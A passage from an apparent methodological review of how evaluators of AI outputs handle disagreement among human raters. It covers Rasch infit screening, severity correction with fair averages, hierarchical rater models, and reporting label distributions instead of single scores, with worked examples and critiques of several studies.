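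The researchers then refitted the models to only the 12 raters' scores and calculated a "fair average" for each essay, the score a rater of average severity would be expected to give it. They used these averages as the reference for judging GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and a single human rater. For the human figures, they picked one of the 12 raters at random for each essay, repeated the draw five times and averaged the results.

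They first checked whether each rater ranked the essays in the same order as the reference. The figures below are rank correlations for four of the scales.

| Rater | Overall score | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single human | .775 | .737 | .723 | .696 |
| GPT-4.1 | .936 | .848 | .810 | .340 |
| Qwen 2.5 | .771 | .753 | .769 | .457 |
| Llama 3.1 | .781 | .814 | .824 | .554 |

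Bannò and colleagues distrust these correlations as a test of feedback, because a rater can do well on one aspect just by judging the whole essay. GPT-4.1's overall scores correlated more strongly with the reference scores for complexity (.927) than its complexity scores did (.848). The researchers therefore also tested whether each rater could find the aspects in which an essay was unusually weak or strong relative to its own average. They measured this with F0.5, which penalises false alarms more heavily than omissions. A rater who flagged every aspect would score about 12 out of 100.

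On weaknesses, GPT-4.1 averaged 33.7, the single human 31.4, Llama 30.9 and Qwen 28.3. On strengths, Llama averaged 35.6, the single human 34.6, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen about 32. The researchers conclude that language models tend to be better than a single human at finding weaknesses, while humans are better at finding strengths. The results for separate aspects support this better than the averages do. At least one model beat the human on seven of the ten aspects for weaknesses, and the human beat all three models on six of the ten for strengths. Two human raters combined did better on average than any of the models.

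### Where the gain in agreement comes from

Most of the 68 excluded raters probably did depart from the model rather than fail by chance. Each had scored 140 essays on every scale, and with that many ratings an infit of 1.5 corresponds to a standardised value of about 3.7, well above the usual cut-off of 2.

The rise in alpha is weaker evidence than it looks because Bannò and colleagues calculated it from the same ratings they used to choose the raters. The model bases its predictions on the pool's ratings, so removing raters whose scores are far from the predictions leaves raters whose scores are closer to each other. Alpha would probably have risen even if the pool had been wrong. For example, if most of the 80 raters had rewarded long essays regardless of quality, raters who did the same would have fitted the model better than those who ignored length.

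One check would be to choose the raters using their scores on half of the essays, then calculate alpha on the other half. With 70 essays in each half, most of the gain would probably remain. That would show that the 12 are a stable group who score similarly, which is part of what supporters of exclusion want. To show that they are also more accurate than the other 68, the researchers would need evidence from outside the pool, such as scores that experts had agreed in advance or the learners' results on another test.

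An evaluator can also choose raters for reasons unrelated to their scores. Cong and colleagues kept all eight human raters in their main analysis of news summaries, but also tried using only the three experts, who had not been picked for agreeing with one another. The quality estimates from seven of the larger AI models had a rank correlation of .41 with those from all eight people, and of .69 with those from the experts alone. This doesn't prove that the experts were right, since experts and AI models could share a bias.

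The comparison with human raters has a related problem. The single human always came from the 12 whose scores made up the reference, so each of these raters was partly compared with themselves. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose any two of $k$ raters correlate at $r$, and the reference is the plain average of all $k$. One rater's correlation with a reference that includes their own scores, and with the average of the others, would be:

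$$\text{included}=\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}\qquad\qquad\text{left out}=r\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{1+(k-2)r}}$$

On the overall score, the 12 raters' correlations with the reference averaged .788. With $k=12$, this implies an average correlation between raters, $r$, of about .59, and a correlation of about .74 between each rater and the other 11 combined. So roughly .05 of the human figure may come from each rater's own scores being part of the reference. GPT-4.1 was far ahead even with this overlap. Qwen and Llama were level with the single human, at .77 to .78, and would probably have been slightly ahead without it.

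The same overlap affects the results for groups of raters. Bannò and colleagues averaged the ratings of two to 12 of the selected raters and found that larger groups did better. Averaging reduces noise, so some improvement is expected, but a group of all 12 is also nearly the same as the reference.

The researchers call their single human an "operational rater", meaning the kind of person a testing organisation would assign to an essay. But an organisation that drew on all 80 raters would usually get someone they had excluded. The human figures therefore come from raters who passed a demanding screening, and the models might look better against an ordinary member of the pool.

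### Eleven tests and two limits

Only 15% of the raters passed, which makes the original pool sound very poor. But a rater had to pass 11 times, and even a modest failure rate on each scale adds up. If 16% of raters failed on any one scale, and failing on one had no connection with failing on another, the share passing all 11 would be:

$$0.84^{11}\approx 0.15$$

That matches the share of raters who passed. On the same assumptions, about 25 of the 80 raters would have failed on exactly one scale, twice as many as the researchers kept. A rater could have scored ten scales acceptably and still had all 11 sets of scores excluded because of misfit on the involvement scale.

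Failures on different scales are probably correlated, since someone careless about logicality is likely to be careless about fluency too. If so, more than 16% of raters must have failed on a typical scale for only 12 to remain. Bannò and colleagues do not report how many scales each excluded rater failed, so it isn't clear whether most of the 68 rated poorly throughout or on only one or two scales.

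The researchers could have removed raters only from the scales on which they misfitted, since each scale had its own model. This would have kept more raters, but a different group would then have set the reference for each aspect. The researchers wanted to compare aspects within an essay, and an apparent weakness in logicality might have reflected the raters who scored it rather than the essay. This was a good reason to use the same raters throughout, though not necessarily to require acceptable fit on every scale.

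The lower limit is harder to justify. A rater may fall below 0.5 by keeping to the middle of the scale, but also by judging much as the pool does with unusually little noise. For their range, Bannò and colleagues cite Linacre's *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean*, which does not treat values below 0.5, or from 1.5 to 2.0, as degrading the measurement. It therefore supports 0.5 to 1.5 as a description of useful ratings, but gives little reason to exclude everything outside that range. Eckes adds that the right limits depend partly on the stakes and on the resources available for studying misfit.

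Linacre advises removing the noisiest raters first and then recalculating, but Bannò and colleagues describe a single round in which they applied both limits to the original 80 raters. Some raters who fell below 0.5 in that pool might have been within the range, and so kept, if the noisiest had been removed first.

### An error in the printed formula

The infit formula that Bannò and colleagues print differs from the standard one. With $X$ for a rating, $E$ for the expected rating and $W$ for its variance, their version is:

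$$\frac{\sum W\,(X-E)^2}{\sum W}$$

The numerator of standard infit contains only the squared residuals, because the variance weights are applied to squared standardised residuals and cancel the variances those were divided by. The printed formula applies the weights to the raw squared residuals, so the variance remains in the numerator.

As a result, the expected value changes from 1 to $\sum W^2/\sum W$, an average of the variances that gives more weight to the larger ones. In the earlier invented example, rater B had an infit of 0.95, but the printed formula gives 0.68, against an expected value of 0.76. The difference would be much greater on a long scale. If every variance were 4, a rater who behaved exactly as the model predicts would get about 4, and the upper limit of 1.5 would exclude them. The printed formula's result also depends on the units. The researchers doubled the scores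 for the ten aspects to remove half points, which would multiply that result by four but leave standard infit unchanged.

The mistake may be only in the write-up. Bannò and colleagues fitted their models with TAM, a package for the statistical language R, and a range of 0.5 to 1.5 makes sense only for standard infit. If they took the infit values from TAM, the mistake did not affect which 12 raters they kept.

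They also reverse the usual interpretation of the limits, writing that values well above 1.5 indicate over-discrimination and values well below 0.5 under-discrimination. Discrimination here means how sharply a rater's scores separate good essays from weak ones. On the standard reading, a high infit means that the ratings are noisier than expected, so they usually separate the essays less well, while a low infit means that the ratings follow the predicted order more closely than expected. Their interpretation is partly defensible because Linacre lists overuse of the extreme categories as one of several causes of high values, and a rater who does this spreads the essays too far apart. The reversal did not change their selection, because they excluded raters at both ends, but it would matter to someone who followed their description and removed raters at one end only.

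### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a more moderate use of infit with far more raters. The team recruited 11,143 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit rather than AI outputs. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from its general sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Each worker received 26 comments, including six from a small reference set that hundreds of others also rated, so the analysts could compare everyone's severity on one scale.

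The team had reason to expect some careless work. It paid a flat $7 for a task with a median time of 49 minutes, so anyone who rushed earned more per hour. For ethical reasons the researchers paid every participant, including those whose answers were unusable, and experienced workers may have known this. The researchers expected poor ratings to make the comments' scores noisier and less reliable. They fitted the Rasch model four times, removing a larger share of low-quality raters as they went and merging some response options.

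Infit was one of their two main criteria. They removed raters whose infit fell outside the range of 0.37 to 1.9, which is much wider than the range Bannò and colleagues used. They set the lower limit to catch a cluster of workers whose ratings were suspiciously predictable.

The other criterion, which did not depend on the model, was how often workers said a comment was about an identity group, such as a race or religion. Workers answered this question first, and answering no let them skip most of the others. At least six of each worker's 26 comments definitely concerned such a group, and the researchers expected the total to be about 18. Most workers reported close to 18, but a smaller cluster reported about one. The researchers removed anyone who found a group in fewer than 20% of their comments.

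These two criteria removed 24% of the workers and left 8,472. The team also excluded people for finishing too quickly, for using internet addresses outside the United States or linked to proxy services, and for extreme severity. By its first count, this left 7,619 workers, a loss of 32%. Sachdeva and colleagues, however, give 8,472 as the number left after all the exclusions, and UC Berkeley's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* gives 7,912 for the public release. Whichever figure is right, the team kept more than two-thirds of its raters, while Bannò and colleagues kept 15%. The essay archive includes all 80 raters, but the public release of the hate speech data omits the excluded workers, so it can't be used alone to check what difference they made.

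The team wanted each rater to interpret the questions consistently, so that one severity number would sum up that person's style. It did not remove people to raise agreement. Its members held that raters need not give the same comment the same answers, and they expected strict and lenient raters to differ. Sachdeva and colleagues regard the severity number as a measure of the rater's perspective. Alpha was below .5 on every question, which they took as a reason to model the raters separately, not as a sign that the data were bad.

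They also found that some of the disagreement came from the response options. Workers had five options for whether a comment called for genocide, which most people would treat as a yes-or-no question. When the researchers cut these to two and merged options on most of the other questions, alpha rose on every question they recoded. An evaluator who had looked only at the raters might have excluded people for disagreement that the form caused.

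Their exclusion of raters with extreme severity is hard to reconcile with this view of disagreement. If severity is a rater's perspective, this exclusion removes people with extreme perspectives. Infit can't justify it, because a rater may be extremely severe and still fit the model well. A possible defence is that it catches people who click "strongly disagree" all the way down the form, but it would also catch someone who has read every comment carefully and sincerely thinks that hardly any of them are hateful.

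## The case for keeping raters and correcting their scores

Excluding a rater discards every score that person gave, including the sound ones. The alternative is to estimate how the rater's scores differ from other raters' and adjust for the difference. This works when the disagreement follows a pattern, as in the earlier example, where rater D always scored one point below rater B.

The idea is well established in educational testing. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, described a model that allows for judges' severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, argue that AI developers have particular reason to use such models. Large testing companies have big pools of trained, experienced raters, so a few unusual ones hardly shift the results. AI developers often hire smaller numbers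 of crowd workers or temporary specialists, so a few harsh raters can shift the results a great deal. Better training would prevent some of these problems, but it is expensive, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish focus on adjusting the scores afterwards.

### How a fair average is calculated

Analysts usually report the corrected score as a fair average, which is the rating they would expect from a rater of average severity. In an example from Winsteps' *Fair average*, one performance receives a 3 from a lenient rater and another receives a 3 from a severe rater. Their fair averages are 2.5 and 3.5, respectively.

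Suppose raters score answers for clarity from 1 to 3, with thresholds at −1 and +1 logits and a criterion difficulty of 0. Two answers each receive a single rating of 2, the first from a rater with a severity of +1 and the second from a rater with a severity of −1.

1. The analyst estimates the two severities from other answers that these raters and their colleagues have both scored.
2. The analyst finds the quality at which the expected rating equals the actual one. On this scale the expected rating is 2 when quality minus severity is 0, so the first answer has a quality of 1 logit and the second a quality of −1.
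3. The analyst replaces each rater's severity with 0 and recalculates the expected rating. The fair averages are 2.4 and 1.6.

For the last step, Linacre tells Facets users in *Expected score* to save the estimates from a first analysis, hold them fixed and remove the rater from the model.

The model estimates each rater's leniency by comparing raters on the outputs they share. Subtracting each rater's average score from all their scores would be cruder. A rater who happened to receive mostly good answers would look lenient, and those answers would lose credit they deserved.

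When every rater has scored every output, correcting for severity does not change the ranking. The same harsh and generous raters have scored each output, so in a Rasch model its total score determines its estimated quality. Bannò and colleagues' fair averages would therefore rank the essays almost exactly as plain averages of the same 12 raters' scores would. The correction matters when different raters score different outputs, as in most crowdsourced evaluations.

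The program also needs an extra assumption to estimate the quality of an answer that has received only 3s, the top score, because no finite quality gives an expected rating of exactly 3.

### Raters who use the scale differently

To account for a rater who keeps to the middle of the scale, the analyst gives each rater their own thresholds. A severity estimate can't describe this habit because severity moves all of a rater's scores in the same direction. Suppose two equally severe raters score from 1 to 5. The first has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 logits. The second has thresholds that are farther apart, at −3, −1, 1 and 3 logits, which makes the middle categories more likely.

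| Quality of the answer | Expected rating, first rater | Expected rating, second rater |
|---|---|---|
| 2 logits | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| −2 logits | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A 4 from the second rater corresponds to about a 4.5 from the first, and a 2 corresponds to about a 1.5. Correcting only for severity would leave both scores unchanged.

Some raters are also less predictable than others. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, allow for this by giving each rater a slope as well as thresholds. In the notation used earlier, with $s_j$ for the rater's slope and $s_i$ for the task's, their model is:

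$$\ln\left(\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}\right)=s_i\,s_j\,(\theta_n-\beta_i-\alpha_j-\tau_{jk})$$

A low slope means a rater's scores depend only weakly on quality, so the model gives them less weight. Raters P and Q, who passed or failed answers in the earlier example, had slopes of 2 and 0.5. The model would weight P's verdict four times as heavily as Q's. Excluding Q would give Q's verdict a weight of zero.

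Uto and Ueno tested the model on artificial data. They generated ratings of 30 examinees on five tasks by ten raters, then replaced half of some raters' scores with random ones. The table shows the error in the estimated abilities, in standard deviations.

| Raters with half their scores randomised | Error with individual thresholds only | Error with individual thresholds and slopes |
|---|---|---|
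| 2 of 10 | .152 | .128 |
| 4 of 10 | .215 | .159 |
| 6 of 10 | .259 | .179 |

The slopes helped most when there were many erratic raters, but even with slopes, the error was 40% higher with six such raters than with two. Uto and Ueno did not try excluding the erratic raters, so the simulation can't show whether discounting them is better than excluding them. There was also little room for improvement because each examinee had 50 ratings. Even in the worst case, the estimates from both models correlated with the true abilities at more than .96.

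They also had 34 university students write four short essays each and grade one another's work. They repeatedly drew five ratings per student at random and measured how well the ability estimates from different draws correlated. The correlation was .597 for plain averages and .651 for the new model's estimates. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with the number of ratings, the correction improved reliability as much as adding slightly more than one rating per student. This comparison measures stability rather than accuracy, and the model had an advantage because its estimates of the raters' habits came from the full data.

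Ten other students graded the same essays under special instructions, and three of them had to read each essay within 15 seconds. Uto and Ueno expected these three to have low slopes, but their slopes were 1.16, 1.34 and 1.18, above the median of .86 for the 34 student writers. The slope did not identify the students who rushed, perhaps because a quick look was enough to judge these essays. The lowest slopes among the ten belonged to students told to overuse certain categories or to grade strictly.

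### Separating the work from the ratings of it

Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, discount erratic raters in a different way. Their model has two stages. First, an examinee's ability determines the probabilities of an "ideal rating" for each piece of work, meaning the score that an unbiased and perfectly reliable rater would give. Then each rater gives a score near the ideal rating. The probability that rater $j$ gives the score $k$ when the ideal rating is $\xi$ is proportional to:

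$$\exp\left(-\frac{\left(k-(\xi+\phi_j)\right)^2}{2\psi_j^2}\right)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the rater's bias, with negative values for severe raters, and $\psi_j$ is the rater's variability. Patz and colleagues applied the model to a fifth-grade mathematics test in Florida. In their first analysis, seven raters scored 557 students' answers to three questions, with two raters for each answer. The table shows what three of the raters would do with an answer whose ideal rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, calculated from the paper's estimates for each rater.

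| Rater | Bias | Variability | Gives a 1 | Gives a 2 | Gives a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 13 | −0.07 | 0.43 | 9% | 87% | 4% |
| 16 | −0.25 | 0.72 | 32% | 52% | 12% |

If raters 16 and 38 disagree about an answer, the model gives most of the weight to rater 38's score. The standard Rasch model has no term for rater variability, so it treats the two as equally reliable.

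Patz and colleagues, however, describe the ideal rating as essentially a consensus among the people who scored the work, not an independent standard, so a rater's apparent reliability depends on who the other raters were. With two ratings per answer, rater 36 had a variability of only 0.05. When the researchers used all six ratings available for each answer and included more questions and raters, rater 36's variability rose to 0.37, while rater 16's fell from 0.72 to 0.56.

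The two-stage model also corrects false precision. The standard model treats each new rating of the same work as fresh evidence about the examinee's ability, so with enough raters it appears to measure ability perfectly, even if the examinee has answered only a few questions. Similarly, a hundred people rating the same ten chatbot answers can establish how good those answers are, but considerable doubt remains about how good the chatbot's other answers would be.

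### Fifteen raters and nineteen sources of summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied correction to human ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of AI models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. Fifteen trained raters scored them from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and the data set contains 6,312 ratings.

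Agreement between raters was poor to moderate. For the 371 summaries that at least two people rated, weighted kappa was .31 for coherence, .47 for overall quality, .48 for coverage and .50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to skewed scores, since most raters gave many 7s and seldom used the bottom of the scale. Exact agreement on accuracy was 68.5%.

Their model gives each rater a severity and individual thresholds, but no slope. Most severities were near zero. Raters 02, 06 and 08 were consistently lenient, while raters 04, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also had widely spaced thresholds for many sources, which is a sign of centrality. The researchers single this rater out for closer examination. The three severe raters were also the ones whose scores did not cluster at 7. They may have been too harsh, or they may have noticed differences that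 the others missed.

The correction changed which AI model ranked first. The table shows the leading AI models under three scoring methods. The partial credit model is a Rasch model with no rater terms.

| Scores used | Adjusted for raters? | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | No | T5, then a model trained on news summaries |
| Partial credit model | No | T5, then the larger human-feedback model |
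| Many-facet Rasch model | Yes | Two human-feedback models, ahead of T5 |

The two winning models had 6.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained both to produce summaries that people preferred. After the correction, their summaries also ranked above those written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that plain averages misrepresent the models because some had lenient raters and others had raters who were harsh or favored the middle of the scale. They note that harsh raters, including rater 10, had scored the larger of the two winning models.

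### Do the nineteen sources share a scale?

This conclusion depends on comparing quality estimates across sources, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each source. They tried a single model with a term for the source but could not estimate it. One likely reason is that each summary comes from only one source. Adding one logit to a source's quality and subtracting one from the quality of each of its summaries would leave every predicted rating unchanged.

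Separate models may have different zero points. Severity is usually measured from the average judge in the analysis, as Winsteps explains. Suppose source A's raters are one logit harsher on average than source B's. A joint model could estimate this difference from summaries that both groups had rated. Separate models would set each group's average severity to zero, so source A's summaries would still come out one logit too low. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not say how they fixed the zero points, but any convention applied within one source would have the same problem.

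If the same people had rated every source, the zero points would be less of a problem, but there would also be less to correct. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A severe rater should therefore have lowered every source's average by a similar amount, so severity is unlikely to explain a large change in the ranking.

Fitting the models separately also weakened the connections between raters. The 371 summaries with more than one rater average about 20 per source across the 19 sources, and connecting 15 raters through pairs takes at least 14 shared summaries. Where connections are missing, the program can assume that every rater received equally good summaries on average, but the correction then depends partly on that assumption. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that small samples may have made many of the threshold estimates noisy.

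The larger human-feedback model had already moved from third to second place in the partial credit model, which does not adjust for rater severity, so correcting for severity cannot explain that part of the change in ranking. Converting ratings to logits stretches the ends of the scale, which can rank a source with many top scores higher than a plain average does.

The new ranking may still be right. To test it, the researchers could fit all the summaries in one model with no source term, give each rater one severity and one set of thresholds throughout, and then average each source's estimated qualities. Sachdeva and Boudol faced a similar problem when they fitted separate scales to human and AI ratings of hateful comments. Before comparing question difficulties, they shifted the human scale so that the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both scales. They then compared the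 spacing of the other questions. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. It shows how to describe raters in more detail than kappa allows, but it doesn't establish that the human-feedback models were better than T5.

### Disagreement without a difference in severity

In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a Rasch model to evaluate CodeHelp, an AI tutor for programming students. Two experts judged 249 of its replies to students on a C++ course against five criteria. Shin and colleagues counted a "partial" rating as not meeting the criterion.

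The experts' severities were −0.036 and +0.036 logits. For a reply with an even chance of meeting a criterion, that difference changes the chance of a yes by less than two percentage points, so there was almost no difference in severity to correct.

This doesn't mean the experts agreed. Cohen's kappa was low to moderate, although exact agreement was fairly high. Shin and colleagues attribute the low kappa to lopsided judgements, which make agreement by chance more likely. That could explain the low kappa on criteria where both experts nearly always said yes, but on three of the five criteria each expert said yes to between 39% and 54% of replies. Two raters who chose their answers by tossing coins would also have equal severities and a low kappa. Severity describes only how often a rater gives high scores, so correcting it leaves all other disagreement in place.

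Shin and colleagues report no infit or outfit values for the experts. They compared models by how well each predicted ratings left out of the analysis, which tests the whole model rather than either rater. Their raw figures also conflict with their estimates.

| Criterion | Judged as met (average of the two experts) | Estimated difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 52% | 1.52 |
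| Locates the mistake | 51% | 1.55 |
| Gives relevant guidance | 40% | 0.00 |
| Gives accurate guidance | 89% | −1.58 |
| Suggests correct next steps | 85% | −1.49 |

Both experts judged every reply on every criterion, so the criterion with the fewest yeses should have the highest difficulty. That criterion was relevant guidance, yet its estimated difficulty in the model is much lower than that of identifying or locating a mistake. The model also adjusts for whether students had supplied enough information, but the adjustment is too small to explain the reversal. The finding that diagnosis is the tutor's main weakness is therefore doubtful until someone reconciles the yes counts with the difficulty estimates.

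### Where correction breaks down

Applying a single severity correction to each rater leaves bias in the scores when a rater's severity varies, as Sachdeva and Boudol often found with AI raters. When they reversed the order of the ten questions about hateful comments, four of the nine models became significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful category were 1.84 times as high in the original order as in the reversed one. Severity also depended on the group a comment attacked. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and group, it differed significantly from the model's usual severity.

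Statisticians can add terms for such effects. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets a rater's severity vary from one subject to the next and depend on the subject rated just before. The model also lets the rater's slope change over a session, as it might with practice or fatigue. But estimating each added term requires data, and Uto and Ueno point out that a more flexible model improves the results only if its better fit outweighs the extra estimation error.

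Flexible statistical models can also hide faults in the questions. Sachdeva and Boudol keep the simple model and look for the cause of any poor fit. Their question about violence had disordered thresholds even though the nine AI raters agreed closely. Correcting individual raters wouldn't fix a scale that fails for all of them, but merging some response options might. If the analyst had given each rater its own thresholds, the statistical model could have attributed the disorder to each rater separately, and the analyst might have missed the fault in the question.

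Random scores can't be corrected because they contain no information about quality. A model that corrects only for severity still gives a rater who scores at random as much weight as anyone else. Slopes and variability terms can reduce that weight, but Patz and colleagues warn that a rater as erratic as their rater 16 can lead to poor ability estimates even in the hierarchical model.

All these models except Mignemi and colleagues' most flexible version also attribute differences between outputs on a given criterion to a single underlying quality. Suppose eight raters prefer detailed answers and two prefer short ones. The estimated quality will mostly follow the eight, and the other two raters' scores will be weakly or even negatively related to it. Uto and Ueno's model doesn't allow negative slopes, so it would give the two raters slopes close to zero. Their scores would remain in the data,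 but their preference would have almost no effect on the result.

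## The case for reporting disagreement as a result

Suppose seven of ten raters find a chatbot's joke harmless and three find it insulting. An evaluator who excludes the three will report that everyone found it harmless. One who averages the scores will report that it is mildly insulting, which may be nobody's opinion. The evaluator could instead report the split. Supporters of this approach argue that questions of offence, helpfulness or taste may have no single right score, so excluding the dissenters or averaging the scores misreports what people think.

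### From crowd truth to human label variation

Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early version of the argument using a task that looks factual. In *Truth Is a Lie*, they asked crowd workers which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms, such as "treats" or "causes". All 13 choices for one sentence named the same relation, while the 12 choices for another covered five options, none of which received more than four. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement often shows that a sentence is vague or ambiguous. They thought that more detailed guidelines would raise agreement only by pushing workers into choices they didn't believe in. They found that the overall pattern of choices stabilized at about 15 to 20 workers per sentence, far more than most evaluations use.

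In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) propose an approach to handling labels after people have given them, which they call data perspectivism. It has a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivists collect many people's labels but still combine them into one label per item, while strong perspectivists keep all the labels when training and testing a model. By this definition, an evaluator who corrects everyone's scores and then reports a single fair average is at most a weak perspectivist. Basile and colleagues apply the argument to more than matters of taste, citing a study of ovarian cancer slides in which kappa for grading was only .25.

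Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to testing in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*. Researchers had begun to train models on people's separate labels, but they still mostly tested those models against one "correct" label per item. The paper traces disagreement to differences between people, ambiguity in the item, and the circumstances in which someone judges it. It argues that removing disagreement may improve test scores but hides what the task is really like.

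*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced "human label variation" as a common term for plausible differences between labels, whether they come from ambiguity, a rater's uncertainty or a real difference of opinion. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both be right. Slips of attention count as errors, but the definition doesn't show how to recognise an error in a set of scores, which Plank lists as an open problem. Plank also urges researchers to publish each rater's labels. The public hate speech corpus described earlier only partly does this, because it omits the excluded workers.

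### Alternatives to a single score

In this invented example, ten raters, five beginners in the subject and five experts, score two answers from 1 to 5.

| | Gave 1 | Gave 2 | Gave 3 | Gave 4 | Gave 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Answer B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 |

Answers A and B have the same mean, but nearly everyone finds A acceptable, while B divides the raters. The simplest alternative to reporting a mean is to publish the whole row.

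The evaluator can also report results by group. If the experts gave all of answer B's 1s and its single 2, their mean is 1.2 and the beginners' mean is 4.8. The answer may be a good introduction that experts find too simple. Reporting by group requires several people in each group, because one person's view is a poor guide to the group's. In a test on toxic comments, *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that a single AI estimate of a group's average judgement was about as accurate as the combined labels of three to five people.

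Even ten raters give only a rough distribution. If 40% of ten randomly sampled people dislike an answer, the share in the population could plausibly be from about 10% to 70%. With 100 people, the range is about 30% to 50%. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting such intervals with results for groups, and James recommends them for agreement statistics too.

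Evaluators can also test an AI model that acts as a rater on how well it predicts the distribution. One common measure is the Manhattan distance, where $p_k$ is the share of people who gave score $k$ and $q_k$ is the share the model predicted:

$$\text{distance}=\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

The result is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for a completely wrong one. Suppose one model predicts that every rater will give every answer a 3. It predicts both means perfectly, but its distances are 0.4 for answer A and 2.0 for answer B, an average of 1.2. Another model always predicts that each score will get 20% of the votes. Its distances are 1.2 and 0.8, an average of 1.0. The second model scores better although it has learned nothing about either answer, so a model can lower its average distance by hedging.

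The Manhattan distance also ignores the order of the scores. If everyone gives a 4, predicting all 5s is as bad as predicting all 1s. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) instead uses squared error on ordered scales, so that larger misses count for more.

The 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a competition for systems that predict people's labels, used only measures of this kind. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), entrants had to predict either the distribution of labels or each rater's label. Fewer teams took part than in the previous edition, and most researchers still don't work this way. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on labelling published from 2020 to 2025 and described a "consensus trap", in which researchers treat disagreement as technical noise.

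Open-ended text is harder to handle because an evaluator must first sort it into categories. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared how often human and AI book reviewers raised each topic. Giving the model a persona in the prompt brought the AI reviews closer to the human distribution than only increasing the randomness of its output did. But grouping the topics differently could change such a result.

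### Majority labels in Arabic sexism detection

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested the argument on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each comment, three native speakers of its dialect decided whether it was sexist. They split two to one on 34.1% of the comments, and a majority label would have hidden those splits.

The researchers compared GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose AI model, with smaller Arabic models that they had trained on the comments. GPT-5.6 Terra scored .799 for matching the majority labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best small model trained on majority labels scored .771. The scores were similar, but the models made opposite kinds of mistakes. False alarms made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, depending on the dialect, and many concerned religious advice about modest dress. The small models more often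 missed sexism that contained no open insult. An evaluator could have found this difference using majority labels alone, by counting false alarms and missed cases separately.

Individual labels can also show when a model's error matches a human rater's judgement. GPT-5.6 Terra and the small models were marked wrong on 30% to 45% of the comments that had split the raters, against 9% to 23% of the others. But on a split comment, one of the three raters also disagrees with the majority, so much of this error is agreement with that rater. The mistakes that Bazaid and Zubiaga examined by hand included 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled not sexist. For 14 of these, one rater had chosen "sexist", and a model that agreed with that rater was marked wrong.

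Training the small models on the distribution of labels helped less than a perspectivist might hope. Their predictions usually moved closer to the raters on split comments and further away on unanimous ones, as would happen if the models spread probability more evenly across the labels on every comment. None of the models could reliably predict which comments would divide people.

Scoring against the distribution can also change a ranking. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 competition on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, where the team that came first when scored against the majority label placed 14th to 16th against the distribution.

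### Enforcing a standard or recording opinions

Whether a dissenting rater has made a mistake depends partly on what the evaluator asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one standard set out in the guidelines. A social media company needs this to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, as in a survey.

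They showed the difference by asking 60 people, in three groups of 20, to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured the agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| What raters had to decide | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they personally felt the post was hateful | None beyond the question | 73.9% | .20 |
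| Whether the post met the criteria for hate speech | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | .78 |
| Whether the post met the criteria for hate speech | A short definition | 72.5% | .15 |

The people in the last group were told to apply a standard, but they agreed no more than those giving personal opinions. They also tended to disagree about the same posts. An evaluator who gives raters a one-line definition of helpfulness may likewise be collecting personal opinions without knowing it.

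In prescriptive work, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear. An evaluator can check a misfitting rater's scores against the guidelines and, if the rater is at fault, retrain or exclude them. Röttger and colleagues say that in descriptive work, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the raters did. The same reasoning applies to infit, which also compares each rater with the pool.

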